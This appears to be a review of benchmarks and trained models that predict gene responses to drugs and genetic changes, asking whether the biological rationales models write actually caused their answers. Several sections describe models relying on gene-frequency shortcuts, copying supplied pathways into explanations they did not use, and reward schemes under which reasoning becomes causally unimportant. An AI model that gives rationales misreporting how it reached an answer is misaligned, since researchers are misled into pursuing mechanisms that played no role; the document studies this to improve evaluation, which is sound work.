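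The baseline can do well overall but badly within a gene. Suppose there are two genes and ten new drugs, and the training data happen to give the right frequencies.

| Gene | New drugs that change it | New drugs that do not | Score for every drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Gene 2 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

If the predictor says yes whenever the score is above 0.5, it is right for 18 of the 20 pairs, or 90%. For the AUROC over all pairs, we compare each of the 10 positives with each of the 10 negatives:

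- In 81 comparisons, the positive is from gene 1 and the negative from gene 2, so the positive ranks higher.
- In 18 comparisons, both are from the same gene and tie, which counts as 9.
- In one comparison, the positive is from gene 2 and the negative from gene 1, so the positive ranks lower.

The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within either gene, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The predictor cannot identify which drug will leave gene 1 unchanged or which will change gene 2, which is what a biologist choosing a drug would want to know.

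The problem extends beyond language models. STATE and PerturbDiff, two recent systems trained directly on cell measurements, scored 0.99 over all pairs in C32 cells but only 0.49 and 0.51 within genes.

Suppose a language model answers yes for gene 1 with all ten drugs, and each time explains that the drug acts on a pathway that controls the gene. It is right nine times out of ten and may name ten different pathways. If we shuffled the drug names, its answers and accuracy would stay the same. High accuracy over all pairs is therefore no evidence that the pathways in the rationales influenced the answers. Gene frequency gives the model a default answer that depends on the gene, and we can detect this only by keeping the gene fixed and changing the drug.

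### CORE: showing both outcomes for the same gene

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy called CORE, for Contrastive Organization of Relational Evidence. For a given gene and a new drug, it retrieves related drugs from the training data and sorts them by whether they changed that gene. The model then judges which group the new drug resembles more.

To decide which drugs are related, CORE uses a knowledge graph that combines five biomedical databases. Two drugs are similar if they lie at similar distances from the same genes in the graph. Each related drug gets a vote equal to the square root of its similarity to the new drug. If V⁺ is the total vote of the drugs that changed the gene and V⁻ is the total vote of those that did not, then

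score = V⁺ / (V⁺ + V⁻)

CORE averages this score with a second one, which applies the same formula to genes that responded similarly to the training drugs. The result is the CORE-Voting prediction, which uses no language model. In CORE-Reasoning, a language model receives the votes, the scores, the drugs on each side and paths through the graph, then makes the final prediction.

One published case is a prediction of whether gemfibrozil, a cholesterol drug, changes the stress gene GADD45B. The drug does not change it. In the training data, 4 of 11 drugs had changed the gene, a frequency of 0.36. Of those four, only oleic acid, a fatty acid, had a vote, which was 0.382. The drugs that had not changed the gene had a total vote of 3.346. Oleic acid's share of all the votes gives a score of 0.382 / 3.728, or about 0.10. Averaging this with the score from similar genes, 0.088, gives 0.095.

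In C32 cells, CORE-Voting raised the AUROC within genes from 0.500 to 0.574 with data on 50 training drugs, and to 0.627 with all 114. On the knockdowns in PerturbQA, the AUROC within genes ranged from 0.684 to 0.729 across the four cell lines. These scores are modest, but they show that the outcomes of related perturbations contain information that gene frequency does not. The AUROC over all pairs in C32 cells hardly changed, because gene frequency had already brought it close to 1.

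Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier prompts to judging each perturbation-gene pair in isolation, without showing how related perturbations differ in their effects on the same gene. But their own VCWorld-style prompt for gemfibrozil listed ten drugs' outcomes for GADD45B, four positive and six negative. It also contained the instruction to "focus primarily on constructing the positive mechanism". Qwen3.5 9B answered yes, with the explanation that gemfibrozil alters fat metabolism, and that this stresses the cell and switches on GADD45B. The explanation cited oleic acid as the closest match, dismissed two of the negative cases as irrelevant and left out the other four. CORE's prompt includes an instruction to compare cases, a different selection of cases and a calculated score, so we can't tell how much of any improvement comes from showing both positive and negative cases.

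### Reasoning over the evidence or repeating the score

The calculated score in the prompt is the biggest difficulty in interpreting CORE-Reasoning. The prompt sets CORE-Voting's result as the default probability and allows only small adjustments when the evidence gives a clear reason. For gemfibrozil, Qwen3.5 9B discussed the drug's mechanism, the cell line's mutations and the graph paths at length, then returned the exact probability in the prompt, 0.095, and recorded its adjustment as zero.

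If the model were adding useful judgment, CORE-Reasoning should rank drugs better than CORE-Voting. In C32 cells, the six models' AUROCs within genes were between 0.51 and 0.57 after the same correction for unanswered questions, and none beat CORE-Voting's 0.574. On the knockdown data, the best model in each cell line was 0.06 to 0.09 below CORE-Voting. The models were given CORE-Voting's ranking but produced worse ones. GPT-5.4 mini was a partial exception, since it did slightly better than CORE-Voting within genes on the measure that gives more weight to positive cases.

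The correction also shrinks the apparent benefit of the CORE prompt. GPT-5.4 mini's published AUROC within genes rose from 0.492 with the VCWorld-style prompt to 0.556 with CORE, but most of that gain came from the model answering 99% of the questions instead of 89%. After the correction, its AUROC rises only from 0.55 to 0.56, and Qwen3.5 9B's rises from 0.54 to 0.57.

The models did not always copy the score. Yuan and colleagues describe five cases in detail, all from Qwen3.5 9B:

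| Drug and gene | What the evidence favoured | Model's probability | Did the gene change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemfibrozil, GADD45B | No change (score 0.095) | 0.095 | No |
| Homoharringtonine, RMEL3 | Change (average of the two scores 0.918) | 0.918 | Yes |
| Mebendazole, KIF14 | Change, weakly (votes of 2.141 to 1.412) | 0.550 | Yes |
| Mitoxantrone, GADD45A | Neither (votes of 0.996 to 1.064) | 1.000 | Yes |
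| Elimusertib, LINC00824 | No change, weakly (score 0.409) | 1.000 | No |

For mitoxantrone, the model sensibly relied on a direct link in the graph recording that the drug raises GADD45A's activity. For elimusertib, its prediction became certain because of paths that belonged to a different drug with a similar name. The model therefore sometimes used evidence other than the score, but these departures from the score did not improve the rankings overall.

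None of the runs hid the score from the model. A version with the drugs and their outcomes but no votes or scores would show what the model can infer on its own. Another test would keep the cases the same and change the score to, say, 0.9. If the answer changed to yes, the score would have caused the change, and we could check whether the model acknowledged this in its rationale. The gemfibrozil rationale might pass this check, since the model states there that it is keeping the default score and cites the low score and the negative votes as the decisive evidence. That explanation of the answer is more believable than the biological discussion above it.

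### Poor reasons and misreported reasons

The results within genes show that the mechanisms in VCWorld-style rationales were nearly useless for predicting which drugs change a gene. The rationales may still accurately report how the models reached their answers, since a faithful rationale can be a poor argument. Yuan and colleagues compared the answers with measurements but did not test whether the stated mechanisms caused the answers.

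The two explanations proposed for the poor predictions have opposite implications for whether a model's rationale is faithful. If the model finds a plausible story and treats it as evidence, the story is a cause of the answer, so the rationale is faithful even though the argument is weak. If the model instead relies on how readily the gene responds in general, a rationale that credits the drug's pathway is unfaithful.

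The best explanation probably depends on the model. The Qwen3.5 models and GPT-5.4 mini had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over all pairs but only about 0.55 within genes, so almost all their success came from telling genes apart. They may have remembered which genes respond easily, or counted the outcomes in the prompt. Either way, a rationale that attributes a correct answer to the drug's particular mechanism is suspect. Mistral 7B could not even tell genes apart. Its many yes answers could come from accepting plausible stories too readily or from a general bias toward yes, and the scores would look the same in both cases.

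A model with an AUROC near 0.5 within genes could also have given answers that varied a great deal from drug to drug but were wrong. For Mistral 7B, the variation is limited. If 92.1% of its answers are yes, two answers picked at random differ with probability 2 × 0.921 × 0.079, or about 15%, and two answers about the same gene can't on average differ much more often than that. The other models could have changed their answers far more often. Measuring this would require replacing the drug, keeping the gene and recording how often the answer flips, much as CellChain's developers exchange evidence between cell lines. Measuring agreement with a reference pathway, as Kim and colleagues do, would not show how often the answers change.

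The two gemfibrozil outputs suggest that the biology in an explanation can be only loosely connected to the answer. Both come from Qwen3.5 9B, and both prompts state that C32 cells have a BRAF mutation and have lost the PTEN gene. With the VCWorld-style prompt, the model wrote that these changes make the cells susceptible to the stress that gemfibrozil causes, and answered yes. With the CORE prompt, it wrote that they do not strengthen the link between the drug and GADD45B, and answered no.

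## Predicting gene responses when pathways are supplied

With the VCWorld-style prompts, the model had to work out for itself how the drug might affect the gene. In Kim and colleagues' PertReason study, the prompt gives the model a treatment, a cell type, a gene and a list of known interactions that connect the treatment to the gene. The model predicts whether the gene's activity will rise, fall or stay the same, and states the mechanism. The researchers score the prediction and the mechanism separately. In a model with no special training for the task, better mechanisms came with hardly any improvement in the predictions.

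### Reference paths chosen to fit the outcome

The benchmark, PertReasonQA, combines drug and genetic experiments on six cell lines and four types of immune cell. For each question, software searches a knowledge graph called OmniPath for routes from the treatment's direct target to the gene. It favours routes through genes that are already active in that cell type, and keeps up to four routes of at most four links each.

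The next step keeps only the routes that match the measured outcome. Each link counts as +1 if it activates and −1 if it inhibits, and the product gives the direction in which the gene should move. For example, the drug IN1451 inhibits MAPK1. If MAPK1 activates HIF1A and HIF1A activates the gene LZIC, the product is (−1) × (+1) × (+1) = −1, so LZIC should fall. It did fall in myeloid cells, so this route could serve as a reference there. If LZIC had risen, the filter would have discarded the route. A link with no known sign can count as either, so a route with one such link can fit both a rise and a fall.

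For a gene that did not change, the filter keeps a route only if the gene's starting level would hide the signal's effect. This happens when an inhibiting signal reaches a gene that is already nearly silent, or an activating signal reaches one already at maximum expression.

A reference path is therefore an explanation selected after the fact. One biology expert checked 160 of them against the literature and judged 58.1% supported, 38.8% uncertain and 3.1% unsupported. The expert found evidence for every required link in only 26.2% of the paths, and evidence from the same cell type or context in 26.9%. The expert judged 72.5% of the paths for drugs supported, compared with 43.8% of the paths for genetic changes. A model can lose marks for giving a mechanism that is at least as well supported as the reference. The benchmark's "mechanistic faithfulness" scores measure only agreement with these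 paths, not what led to the model's answer.

### Four versions of the prompt

The researchers varied what the prompt contained:

- **No path:** the prompt has no interactions, and the model must find a mechanism from memory.
- **Unconditional path:** the routes come from the whole graph, whatever the cell type.
- **Cell-conditioned path:** the routes take account of which genes are active in the cell. This is the default.
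- **Reference path:** the prompt has only routes that passed the outcome filter. Their signs largely give away the answer, so this version shows how well a model could do with ideal evidence.

The first version, the prompt without a path, is not a strict names-only control. In a published example about the diabetes drug alogliptin and the gene ARHGEF19, it still lists the four genes on the route and their starting levels, and omits only the links between them.

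Kim and colleagues measure predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for genes that rose, genes that fell and genes that stayed the same. Guessing scores about 0.333. They measure the mechanism by edge recall (the share of reference links that the model reproduces) and path connectivity (the share of responses with a connected path). A joint score then sorts responses by whether the prediction is right and whether the mechanism counts as "correct", meaning it has a connected path and an edge recall of at least 0.5.

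The model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then the list of links. These scores use only the list, so the scored mechanism was written after the answer and cannot have influenced it, although the earlier reasoning could have.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, before any training on the benchmark.

| Measure | No path | Cell-conditioned path |
|---|---|---|
| Edge recall | 0.135 | 0.840 |
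| Path connectivity | 0.865 | 0.989 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.343 | 0.364 |
| Wrong answer with a "correct" reason | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| Right answer with an "incorrect" reason | 26.9% | 2.6% |

The explanations went from missing most of the mechanism to including most of it, but the predictions stayed close to guessing. The SUMMER method showed the same pattern with the same model, as did two much stronger models on a sample of 1,991 questions. Supplying the paths raised GPT-5.6 Sol's edge recall from 0.225 to 0.823, but its balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.440 to 0.437. GPT-5.4's edge recall rose from 0.198 to 0.750, while its accuracy fell from 0.405 to 0.386.

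### Copying the path, or using it badly

The simplest explanation is that the models copied the supplied links into their mechanisms and got their answers another way. Copying is enough for a high score because the supplied lists must contain nearly all the reference links. After training, a version of the same model reproduced 97.9% of those links when it had the supplied routes and only 34.2% when it did not. Copying irrelevant links as well would not lower the score, since edge recall did not change when the researchers padded reference mechanisms with irrelevant interactions from the graph.

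The joint scores also suggest that the listed mechanism and the answer were only weakly related. Across all 29,477 test questions, untrained Qwen3-4B answered correctly 37% of the time when the mechanism it listed was "correct" and 26% of the time when it was not. This difference is modest, given that the mechanism is supposed to explain the answer.

A model can use a supplied path and still predict the wrong response, so poor accuracy does not prove that it ignored the path. In one published case, Qwen3-4B predicted how the cancer drug regorafenib affects expression of the gene NOBOX. For A549 lung cancer cells, its rationale followed one supplied path link by link and predicted a rise, but expression did not change. For MCF7 breast cancer cells, its rationale identified a conflict between the supplied paths and it answered "unchanged", but expression fell. Both rationales read like attempts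 to use the evidence, and if they were, they may accurately describe how the model reached its wrong answers.

The supplied routes can mislead the model. The default list includes routes that fail the outcome filter, so some routes may imply an increase and others a decrease for the same gene. For the many genes that did not change, a route from the treatment to the gene can lead the model to predict a change unless the model also considers the gene's starting level.

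Answers can also change while average accuracy stays flat. With paths supplied, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 0.405 to 0.515 in one of the ten test groups and fell from 0.483 to 0.407 in another. Each group has at most 200 questions, so some of this could be chance, but changes of this size suggest that the paths altered a fair number of answers and that the gains and losses cancelled out. Measuring the flip rate, the share of answers that change, would settle the question. One could reverse the sign of a single supplied link and check whether the answer changes. If the model lists the reversed link but keeps its answer, it is copying the link into its explanation without using it to reach the answer.

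### Training on mechanisms: PertReasonLM

Kim and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on the benchmark in stages to produce PertReasonLM. In the first stage, the model learned to predict outcomes without explanations, and its balanced accuracy with supplied paths rose from 0.364 to 0.613. In the second, it learned to fill in hidden signs on known links and to write explanations, using examples that another copy of Qwen3-4B had written from the reference paths. Its balanced accuracy rose to 0.681.

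The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight responses to each prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was

reward = 0.8 × answer + 0.2 × mechanism

The answer term is 1 or 0. The mechanism term is the average score of the reference links. A link scores 1 if its sign is right, 0.4 if no sign is stated, 0.25 if the sign is wrong and 0 if the link is missing. Accuracy reached 0.704.

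There is some evidence that the model may predict better because it now reasons through the mechanism. The researchers gave another copy of the model more outcome-only training instead of the explanation stage, matching either the number of examples or the amount of text. The copy trained with explanations did better in all eight comparison groups. For unfamiliar genetic changes in an unfamiliar cell line, it scored 0.743, against 0.601 with the same number of examples and 0.593 with the same amount of text. However, on combinations of two genetic changes, accuracy fell from 0.554 to 0.535 after the explanation stage.

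Removing the paths gives a different impression. The table shows the model after the second stage.

| Prompt | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No path | 0.677 |
| Unconditional path | 0.666 |
| Cell-conditioned path | 0.681 |
| Reference path | 0.792 |

Removing the default paths lowered the model's performance by 0.004. Without them, 46% of its responses gave the right answer with an "incorrect" reason. Most of what the model had learned was evidently in its weights rather than in the prompt, and Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that it recalls regularities in how genes respond.

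One such regularity may come from the benchmark. The prompt gives the gene's starting level as low, medium or high. The filter for unchanged genes keeps only those with a low or high level, so a medium level in a test question always means that the gene rose or fell. The published examples fit this rule. LZIC starts at a medium level in myeloid cells and T cells, where IN1451 lowers it, and at a low level in natural killer cells, where it does not change. The trained model got all three right and explained the last by a "floor effect". That explanation may be biologically sound, but a model that had only learned to connect "low" with "unchanged" could also produce it.

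This shortcut could also account for part of the benefit of the explanation stage. The outcome-only examples did not have to pass the filter, so more of them would not teach the rule. But the shortcut can't account for all of the improvement. On questions for which the graph had no route, where the rule need not hold, the trained model still averaged 0.63 across eight groups, compared with about 0.35 for the untrained model. A baseline that used only the starting level would show how much the shortcut contributes.

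The reference-path result is the best evidence that the trained model can use a pathway. Replacing the default routes with ones that fit the outcome raised accuracy from 0.681 to 0.792 on the same questions, so the supplied signs must have changed many answers. The counts for all 29,477 questions show that it is less clear whether the stated mechanism accounts for those answers.

| Model, with default paths | Answers right when the reason is "correct" | Answers right when the reason is "incorrect" | Number of "incorrect" reasons |
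|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 37% | 26% | 3,231 |
| After the explanation stage | 72% | 81% | 1,028 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74% | 81% | 420 |

After training, the model was right slightly more often when its mechanism failed the test than when it passed, so it could answer correctly without a mechanism that passed. This does not show that a failing mechanism helps, because the few failures may have come from easier questions.

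Kim and colleagues describe the last stage as tightening the agreement between answers and mechanisms, and right answers with an "incorrect" reason fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. The reward could hardly have caused this drop by tying answers to mechanisms, because it scores the two separately and adds the scores. A response earns the full reward if the answer and the links are both right, even if the links imply the opposite answer. The model also lists the links after giving its answer. With paths in the prompt, its edge recall was 0.979 both before and after this stage. The mechanism score therefore can't have differed much among the eight responses, so the answer score probably accounts for most of this stage's effect.

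The explanations did improve. In a further review, evaluators scored each mechanism by fixed rules without knowing which model had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, biological support averaged 0.869 for PertReasonLM and 0.569 for untrained Qwen3-4B. This improvement is useful to a biologist who wants a well-supported hypothesis. However, the evaluators also saw the measured outcome, which may have favored models that predict better.

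### PertMind: a reward for pathway directions

In *PertMind*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to reward an intermediate biological claim that experiments can check. They also started from Qwen3-4B, and took their questions from Tahoe-100M, a collection of about 100 million single-cell profiles from drug-treated cell lines. For each drug, cell line and gene, the prompt names up to three Reactome pathways that contain the gene. The model first predicts whether each pathway's activity goes up, goes down or does not change, then writes an explanation, and finally predicts the gene's response. Unlike the list of links in PertReason, the rewarded pathway predictions come before the answer and could influence it.

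To score a pathway prediction, the researchers used the measured responses of the pathway's other genes. They left out the gene in question, because otherwise the pathway label would partly contain the answer. Each gene's change counts for more if it is statistically stronger. A pathway counts as "up" if the weighted average is at least 0.20 and at least 60% of the genes with a nonzero effect moved upwards. If the evidence is too mixed, the prediction for that pathway earns nothing and costs nothing, and the model doesn't know which pathways count. The reward is

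reward = gene + 0.15 × pathway + 0.05 × format

where the gene term is 1 or 0 and the pathway term is the share of scored pathways that the model got right. A response that is right about the gene and one of two pathways, in the required format, earns 1 + 0.075 + 0.05 = 1.125. One that is wrong about the gene can earn at most 0.20, so a good pathway prediction never makes up for a wrong answer.

Before this stage, the researchers gave the model supervised training on its own responses, keeping only those that had the right answer, cited the supplied evidence and gave a complete chain from drug to gene. The finished model, PertMind, matched or slightly exceeded VCWorld with Gemini 2.5 Flash on average across five cell lines absent from its training data. This is a good result for a model of its size, but VCWorld is a weak standard because gene frequency alone can rank the pairs almost perfectly.

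The comparisons between versions of PertMind are more informative. Supervised training gave the first large gain, and reinforcement learning with only the gene reward added a modest one. Listing the pathways in the prompt gave no further gain, but also rewarding the model's predictions about them gave the best results. When the researchers shuffled the pathway labels, so that the model earned rewards for wrong directions, it did worse than after supervised training alone. Wu, Tang and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on correct biology, not just on an extra reward or a more structured response. The comparison has no error bars, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

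The shuffled version is a good control for that claim, but it does not establish what causes the gene prediction. Correct pathway labels contain measurements of many other genes in the same cells. Learning to predict them could teach the model how a drug affects a cell, which could improve the gene prediction directly, even if the model does not use the pathway directions it wrote. The reward does not require the pathway and gene predictions to agree. The researchers had a biological reason for this, since feedback can push a gene against the trend of its pathway. As a result, though, a model can write "pathway up, gene down" and receive the full reward without explaining why.

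The prompt also includes past cases with their outcomes, which are an easier source for the answer. Some may involve the same drug and gene in a different cell line. For example, if the model is asked how DUSP6 responds to trametinib in one melanoma line, the prompt might contain the response measured in another cell line. The model could repeat that result and still write a fluent passage about MAPK signalling.

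Wu, Tang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes the model rely more on useful strategies it already had, because the untrained model usually produced the right label at least once in up to 50 attempts, even though its most common answer was often wrong. With only three labels, however, ten random guesses would include the right one 98% of the time (1 − (2/3)^10), so this result is weak evidence about the model's reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the reward does not verify the written explanation, that the model may get the right outcome by a shortcut, and that their filters cannot establish whether an explanation reports how the model reached its answer.

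### DC-W2S: scoring every step

A reward based only on the final answer is the same for a sound argument and for a lucky guess with an invented pathway. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, consider the lucky guess arguably more dangerous than an obvious mistake, because it can lead researchers to pursue the wrong mechanism. They trained a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step of an explanation.

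Expert labels for millions of steps would be too expensive, so the dual-consensus weak-to-strong method used two kinds of automatic label on 351,000 explanations that Qwen3-4B had written for PerturbQA questions. In one, a larger language model judged each step as correct or incorrect. In the other, smaller models continued the explanation eight times from that step, and the step counted as correct if about half or more of the continuations reached the right answer. A majority vote settled disagreements. The method sorts the labels by whether the judges agree on the step and whether they also agree on similar steps elsewhere, and can then train on the more reliable labels. On a cell line that was not in the training data, training on 100,000 selected explanations worked about as well as training on all 351,000.

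The reward model picks the highest-scoring of eight explanations and leaves the model that wrote them unchanged. Chan and colleagues report the results as F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that are right with the share of actual positives found. On average across four cell lines and both PerturbQA tasks, F1 was 55.1 for a single response, 57.8 for the most common of eight answers and 68.5 for the reward model's choice. On the unseen cell line alone, it rose from 53.2 to 64.0. The gains were smaller on a disease task from BioReason, a system that also reads DNA, where accuracy rose from 80.7% for a single response to 86.2% with the best version of the reward model.

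So choosing explanations by their steps leads to better answers. This may be because better steps produce better answers, but the reward model might also have learned to recognise the right answer. Both kinds of label depend on the right answer. The judging model was given the true outcome and told to consider whether each step moved towards it, and continuations count as successes only if they reach it. The reward model also scores the answer itself, as the last step.

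Chan and colleagues ran their method with and without SUMMER's gene summaries in the prompt. The table averages their F1 scores over the four cell lines.

| Task and method | Question only | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Did the gene change? Single response | 20.3 | 39.3 |
| Did the gene change? Best of eight | 57.6 | 58.8 |
| Did it rise or fall? Single response | 40.0 | 70.8 |
| Did it rise or fall? Best of eight | 61.6 | 78.2 |

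In the first task, the summaries nearly doubled the score of a single response, but they made almost no difference once the reward model chose among eight responses. The evidence would probably have mattered more if the reward model had been selecting the explanations that used it best. The reward model seems to have contributed much of the prediction itself, perhaps because it had learned which genes respond easily. The summaries still mattered a good deal for predicting direction, so the explanation the reward model selects there may depend more on the evidence.

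The labels based on continuations seem closer to a causal test because they show what happens after a given step. But they measure whether the model reaches the right answer from that step, not whether the step helped. If the model answers correctly nine times out of ten from the question alone, it will also do so about nine times out of ten after an irrelevant sentence about the cell cycle, and that sentence will be labeled correct. Testing whether a step helped would require comparing the success rate before and after it, or replacing it with its opposite.

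### Does rewarding a mechanism make it the cause?

It plausibly could, because an answer can depend on the text before it. If training explanations always end in the right answer, the model can learn to take its answer from the explanation. PertReasonLM's training texts have this property because the model that wrote them was given the outcome and had to derive it from the path. When such a text ends with "LZIC therefore falls", the answer "down" is almost certain.

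This still leaves open what made the model write that LZIC falls. The cause could be the links in the preceding sentences, or it could be a remembered response or the word "low" in the prompt, with the links written to fit that answer. Rewarding a match with the reference doesn't distinguish between these causes, because they can all produce the same text.

Experiments outside biology suggest that rewards for answers do not reliably make reasoning matter. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematical problem. They cut off its reasoning after each token, forced it to answer, and compared the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. They averaged the differences:

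importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and JS is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the final answer already has a probability of 95% before the reasoning starts and stays there, the importance is close to zero. Importance fell during training in 19 of the 40 tasks and finished below 0.1 in 18. In tasks where the reasoning mattered little, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better.

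A small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before reinforcement learning raised the importance, which is mildly encouraging for PertReasonLM and PertMind, since both had such a stage. Adding importance to the reward also raised it, and accuracy was as good as with the answer reward alone. The importance reward measures whether the answer depends on the text, while the biological rewards measure whether the text matches a reference or an experiment. A training scheme could use both, since without the importance reward nothing pushes the model to base its answer on the mechanism it describes.

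Requiring both the answer and the reasoning to be right may not be enough either. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, tried giving credit only when the answer was correct and a consistent chain of thought supported it. The models fell back on shortcuts and did not learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), on models that rate image quality, notes that a text may contain enough to support an answer even though the model did not need the text to reach it.

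PertMind would be a good model for testing this in biology because it writes its pathway directions before the gene prediction. One could change "MAPK signalling: down" to "up" in a response about trametinib and DUSP6, remove the explanation that follows, and let the model continue. If the gene prediction switches from down to up, the stated direction influenced it. If the model still answers "down" and writes a new explanation to reconcile the two, training has taught it to predict both the pathway and the gene correctly, but it does not base the gene prediction on the stated pathway direction.

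## Changing the evidence while the question stays the same

CellChain, the October 2026 benchmark by Xia and colleagues, tests whether models' answers depend on the supplied evidence. It has 590 biological cases, each in four versions that differ only in their evidence, for a total of 2,360 versions.

### Three tasks

The prompts hide which gene, cytokine or drug the experimenters used, so that a model can't answer by recalling a published result.

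In each of the 240 cases in the gene-dependency task, experimenters reduced the activity of one gene in one of two cell lines. The model predicts whether the cells' need for that gene is strong, moderate, or weak to absent. The correct answer comes from separate experiments on how well cells grow without the gene, and the researchers left out genes close to the boundary between two categories. The first version of each case gives minimal evidence. The next adds a description of the gene's protein, the one after that also includes its Reactome pathways, and the last also includes the measured changes in other genes' activity.

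In each of the cytokine task's 110 cases, immune cells received one of 11 cytokines, proteins that carry signals between cells. The model picks the right cytokine and its receptor from four options. The evidence comes in four versions, all of which include the cells' measured gene response. The first has only that response, the second adds annotations of biological processes, the third adds the cell type and donors, and the fourth adds both within the same total amount of evidence.

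In the drug task (240 cases), the model picks which of two cell lines is more sensitive to a drug. The first version gives background information, and the second adds both lines' measured gene responses to the drug. The third also adds each line's history, a record of how sensitive it was to other drugs. The fourth swaps the two lines' histories.

The table shows the average effect on the accuracy of 18 models.

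| Task | Change in the evidence | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene dependency | Protein description added | +3.3 | +2.2 to +4.5 |
| Gene dependency | Pathways added next | +3.8 | +1.7 to +5.9 |
| Gene dependency | Measured gene responses added last | −0.4 | −1.1 to +0.3 |
| Cytokine | Process annotations added | +42.4 | +28.2 to +56.0 |
| Cytokine | Cell type and donors added | −0.3 | −2.0 to +1.4 |
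| Drug | Measured gene responses added | −3.0 | −6.6 to +1.0 |
| Drug | Responses and matched histories added | +6.2 | −0.3 to +12.2 |
| Drug | Matched histories instead of swapped ones | +13.0 | +0.5 to +24.5 |

The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the genes, cytokines or drugs. They are wide for the cytokine and drug tasks, which have only 11 cytokines and 26 drugs. They don't measure how other models would perform.

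The measured gene responses are the experimental results themselves, yet they gave no clear benefit in any task. In the gene-dependency task they came last, after the protein descriptions and pathways, so they may have repeated what those already implied. In the cytokine task, models given only the measured response were right 19% of the time on average, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The averages also combine models that responded very differently to the evidence. The protein descriptions raised the accuracy of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 13.5 to 18.0 points, but did not change the accuracy of 11 other models. Four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, gave the same answer to all 240 gene-dependency cases even when they had all the evidence.

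### Why the cytokine result may be a giveaway

The process annotations raised average accuracy in the cytokine task from 19% to 61%. But the annotations describe the cytokine that the experimenters used, so the correct answer determined which annotations went into the prompt. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models connected the measured gene response to a biological process, and the process to a cytokine.

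One published example uses monocytes, a type of white blood cell. The prompt lists genes whose activity rose or fell, then processes such as "leukocyte chemotaxis" and "T-cell activation". The four options are leptin, an interferon, IL-1 alpha and IL-16, each with its receptor. IL-16 is known for attracting T cells through its receptor, CD4. A model that has learned this can match these processes to IL-16 without using the monocytes' response.

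Xia and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the models combined the response with the mechanism. The result for their version with both kinds of extra evidence is consistent with a giveaway. That version has fewer process annotations, to make room for the cell type and donors, and its accuracy was 5.1 points lower than expected from the separate effects (95% interval 1.6 to 8.9).

No version includes the annotations without the measured response. If models did equally well with only the annotations, a rationale that traced the answer to the measured genes would be unfaithful, even if every step were true.

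### How many answers changed

In all three tasks, the flip rate, which is the sum of corrections (C), new errors (D) and switches between wrong answers (W), could be far larger than the change in accuracy. In the gene-dependency task, adding measured gene responses changed 9.5% of the answers but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. In the cytokine task, adding the cell type and donors changed 24.1% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Many of the changes in the cytokine task were probably switches between wrong answers, since the models were rarely right to begin with.

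The drug histories had the largest effect. Replacing swapped histories with matched ones changed 75.1% of the answers and raised accuracy by 13.0 points. With only two cell lines to choose from, a wrong answer can't become a different wrong answer. W can therefore come only from invalid outputs, which were rare, so we can treat it as zero:

C + D = 75.1

C − D = 13.0

C = (75.1 + 13.0) / 2 ≈ 44

D = (75.1 − 13.0) / 2 ≈ 31

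Out of every 100 answers, matching the histories corrected about 44, made about 31 wrong and left 25 as they were.

Correct evidence made so many answers wrong because a cell line's sensitivity to other drugs is only a rough guide to its sensitivity to the drug in question. Xia and colleagues tested a simple rule that picks the line with the higher average past sensitivity, and it was right 64.2% of the time. Swapping the histories reverses every answer the rule gives, so it is then right only 35.8% of the time. The table compares the rule with five of the models.

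| Predictor | Accuracy with matched histories | Accuracy with swapped histories |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 35.1% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 59.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B did exactly as well as the rule in both versions, and no model did better than the rule with matched histories. Any other use the models made of the gene responses and drug targets in the prompt did not improve their accuracy.

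Llama 3.3 70B did worse with the correct histories than with the swapped ones. It probably read the scale backwards, because a higher percentile in the histories means greater sensitivity, while a higher score in the measurement it had to predict means lower sensitivity. Its answers seem to have depended heavily on the histories, even though it probably misread them. Eleven models gained about 20 to 28 points and five lost up to 21, for an average gain of 13.0 points.

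Hunyuan 1.8B always picked the option in the same position, so reversing the order of the two cell lines must have changed all its predictions. This model accounts for 5 to 6 percentage points of the 20.1% of predictions that changed across all the models. The rest came from models that used the evidence but were also influenced by position. Position also affects models that choose genes from ranked lists.

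### Which explanations could be faithful

CellChain does not score rationales. Its prompts require a short structured answer, and the gene-dependency prompt forbids further explanation. The results therefore show only which explanations could be faithful.

In one published drug prompt, the average gene response at the highest dose is about twice as strong in cell line B as in line A (0.96 and 0.46), which might suggest that B is more sensitive. The lines' histories with other drugs point to A, whose listed percentile is 0.58, while B's are about 0.06. The prompt also names PLK1, a protein that dividing cells need, as one of the drug's targets. If a model picks A but switches to B when the histories are swapped, "A was more sensitive to other drugs" could be a faithful explanation. A paragraph about how A depends on PLK1 would leave out the evidence that determined the answer.

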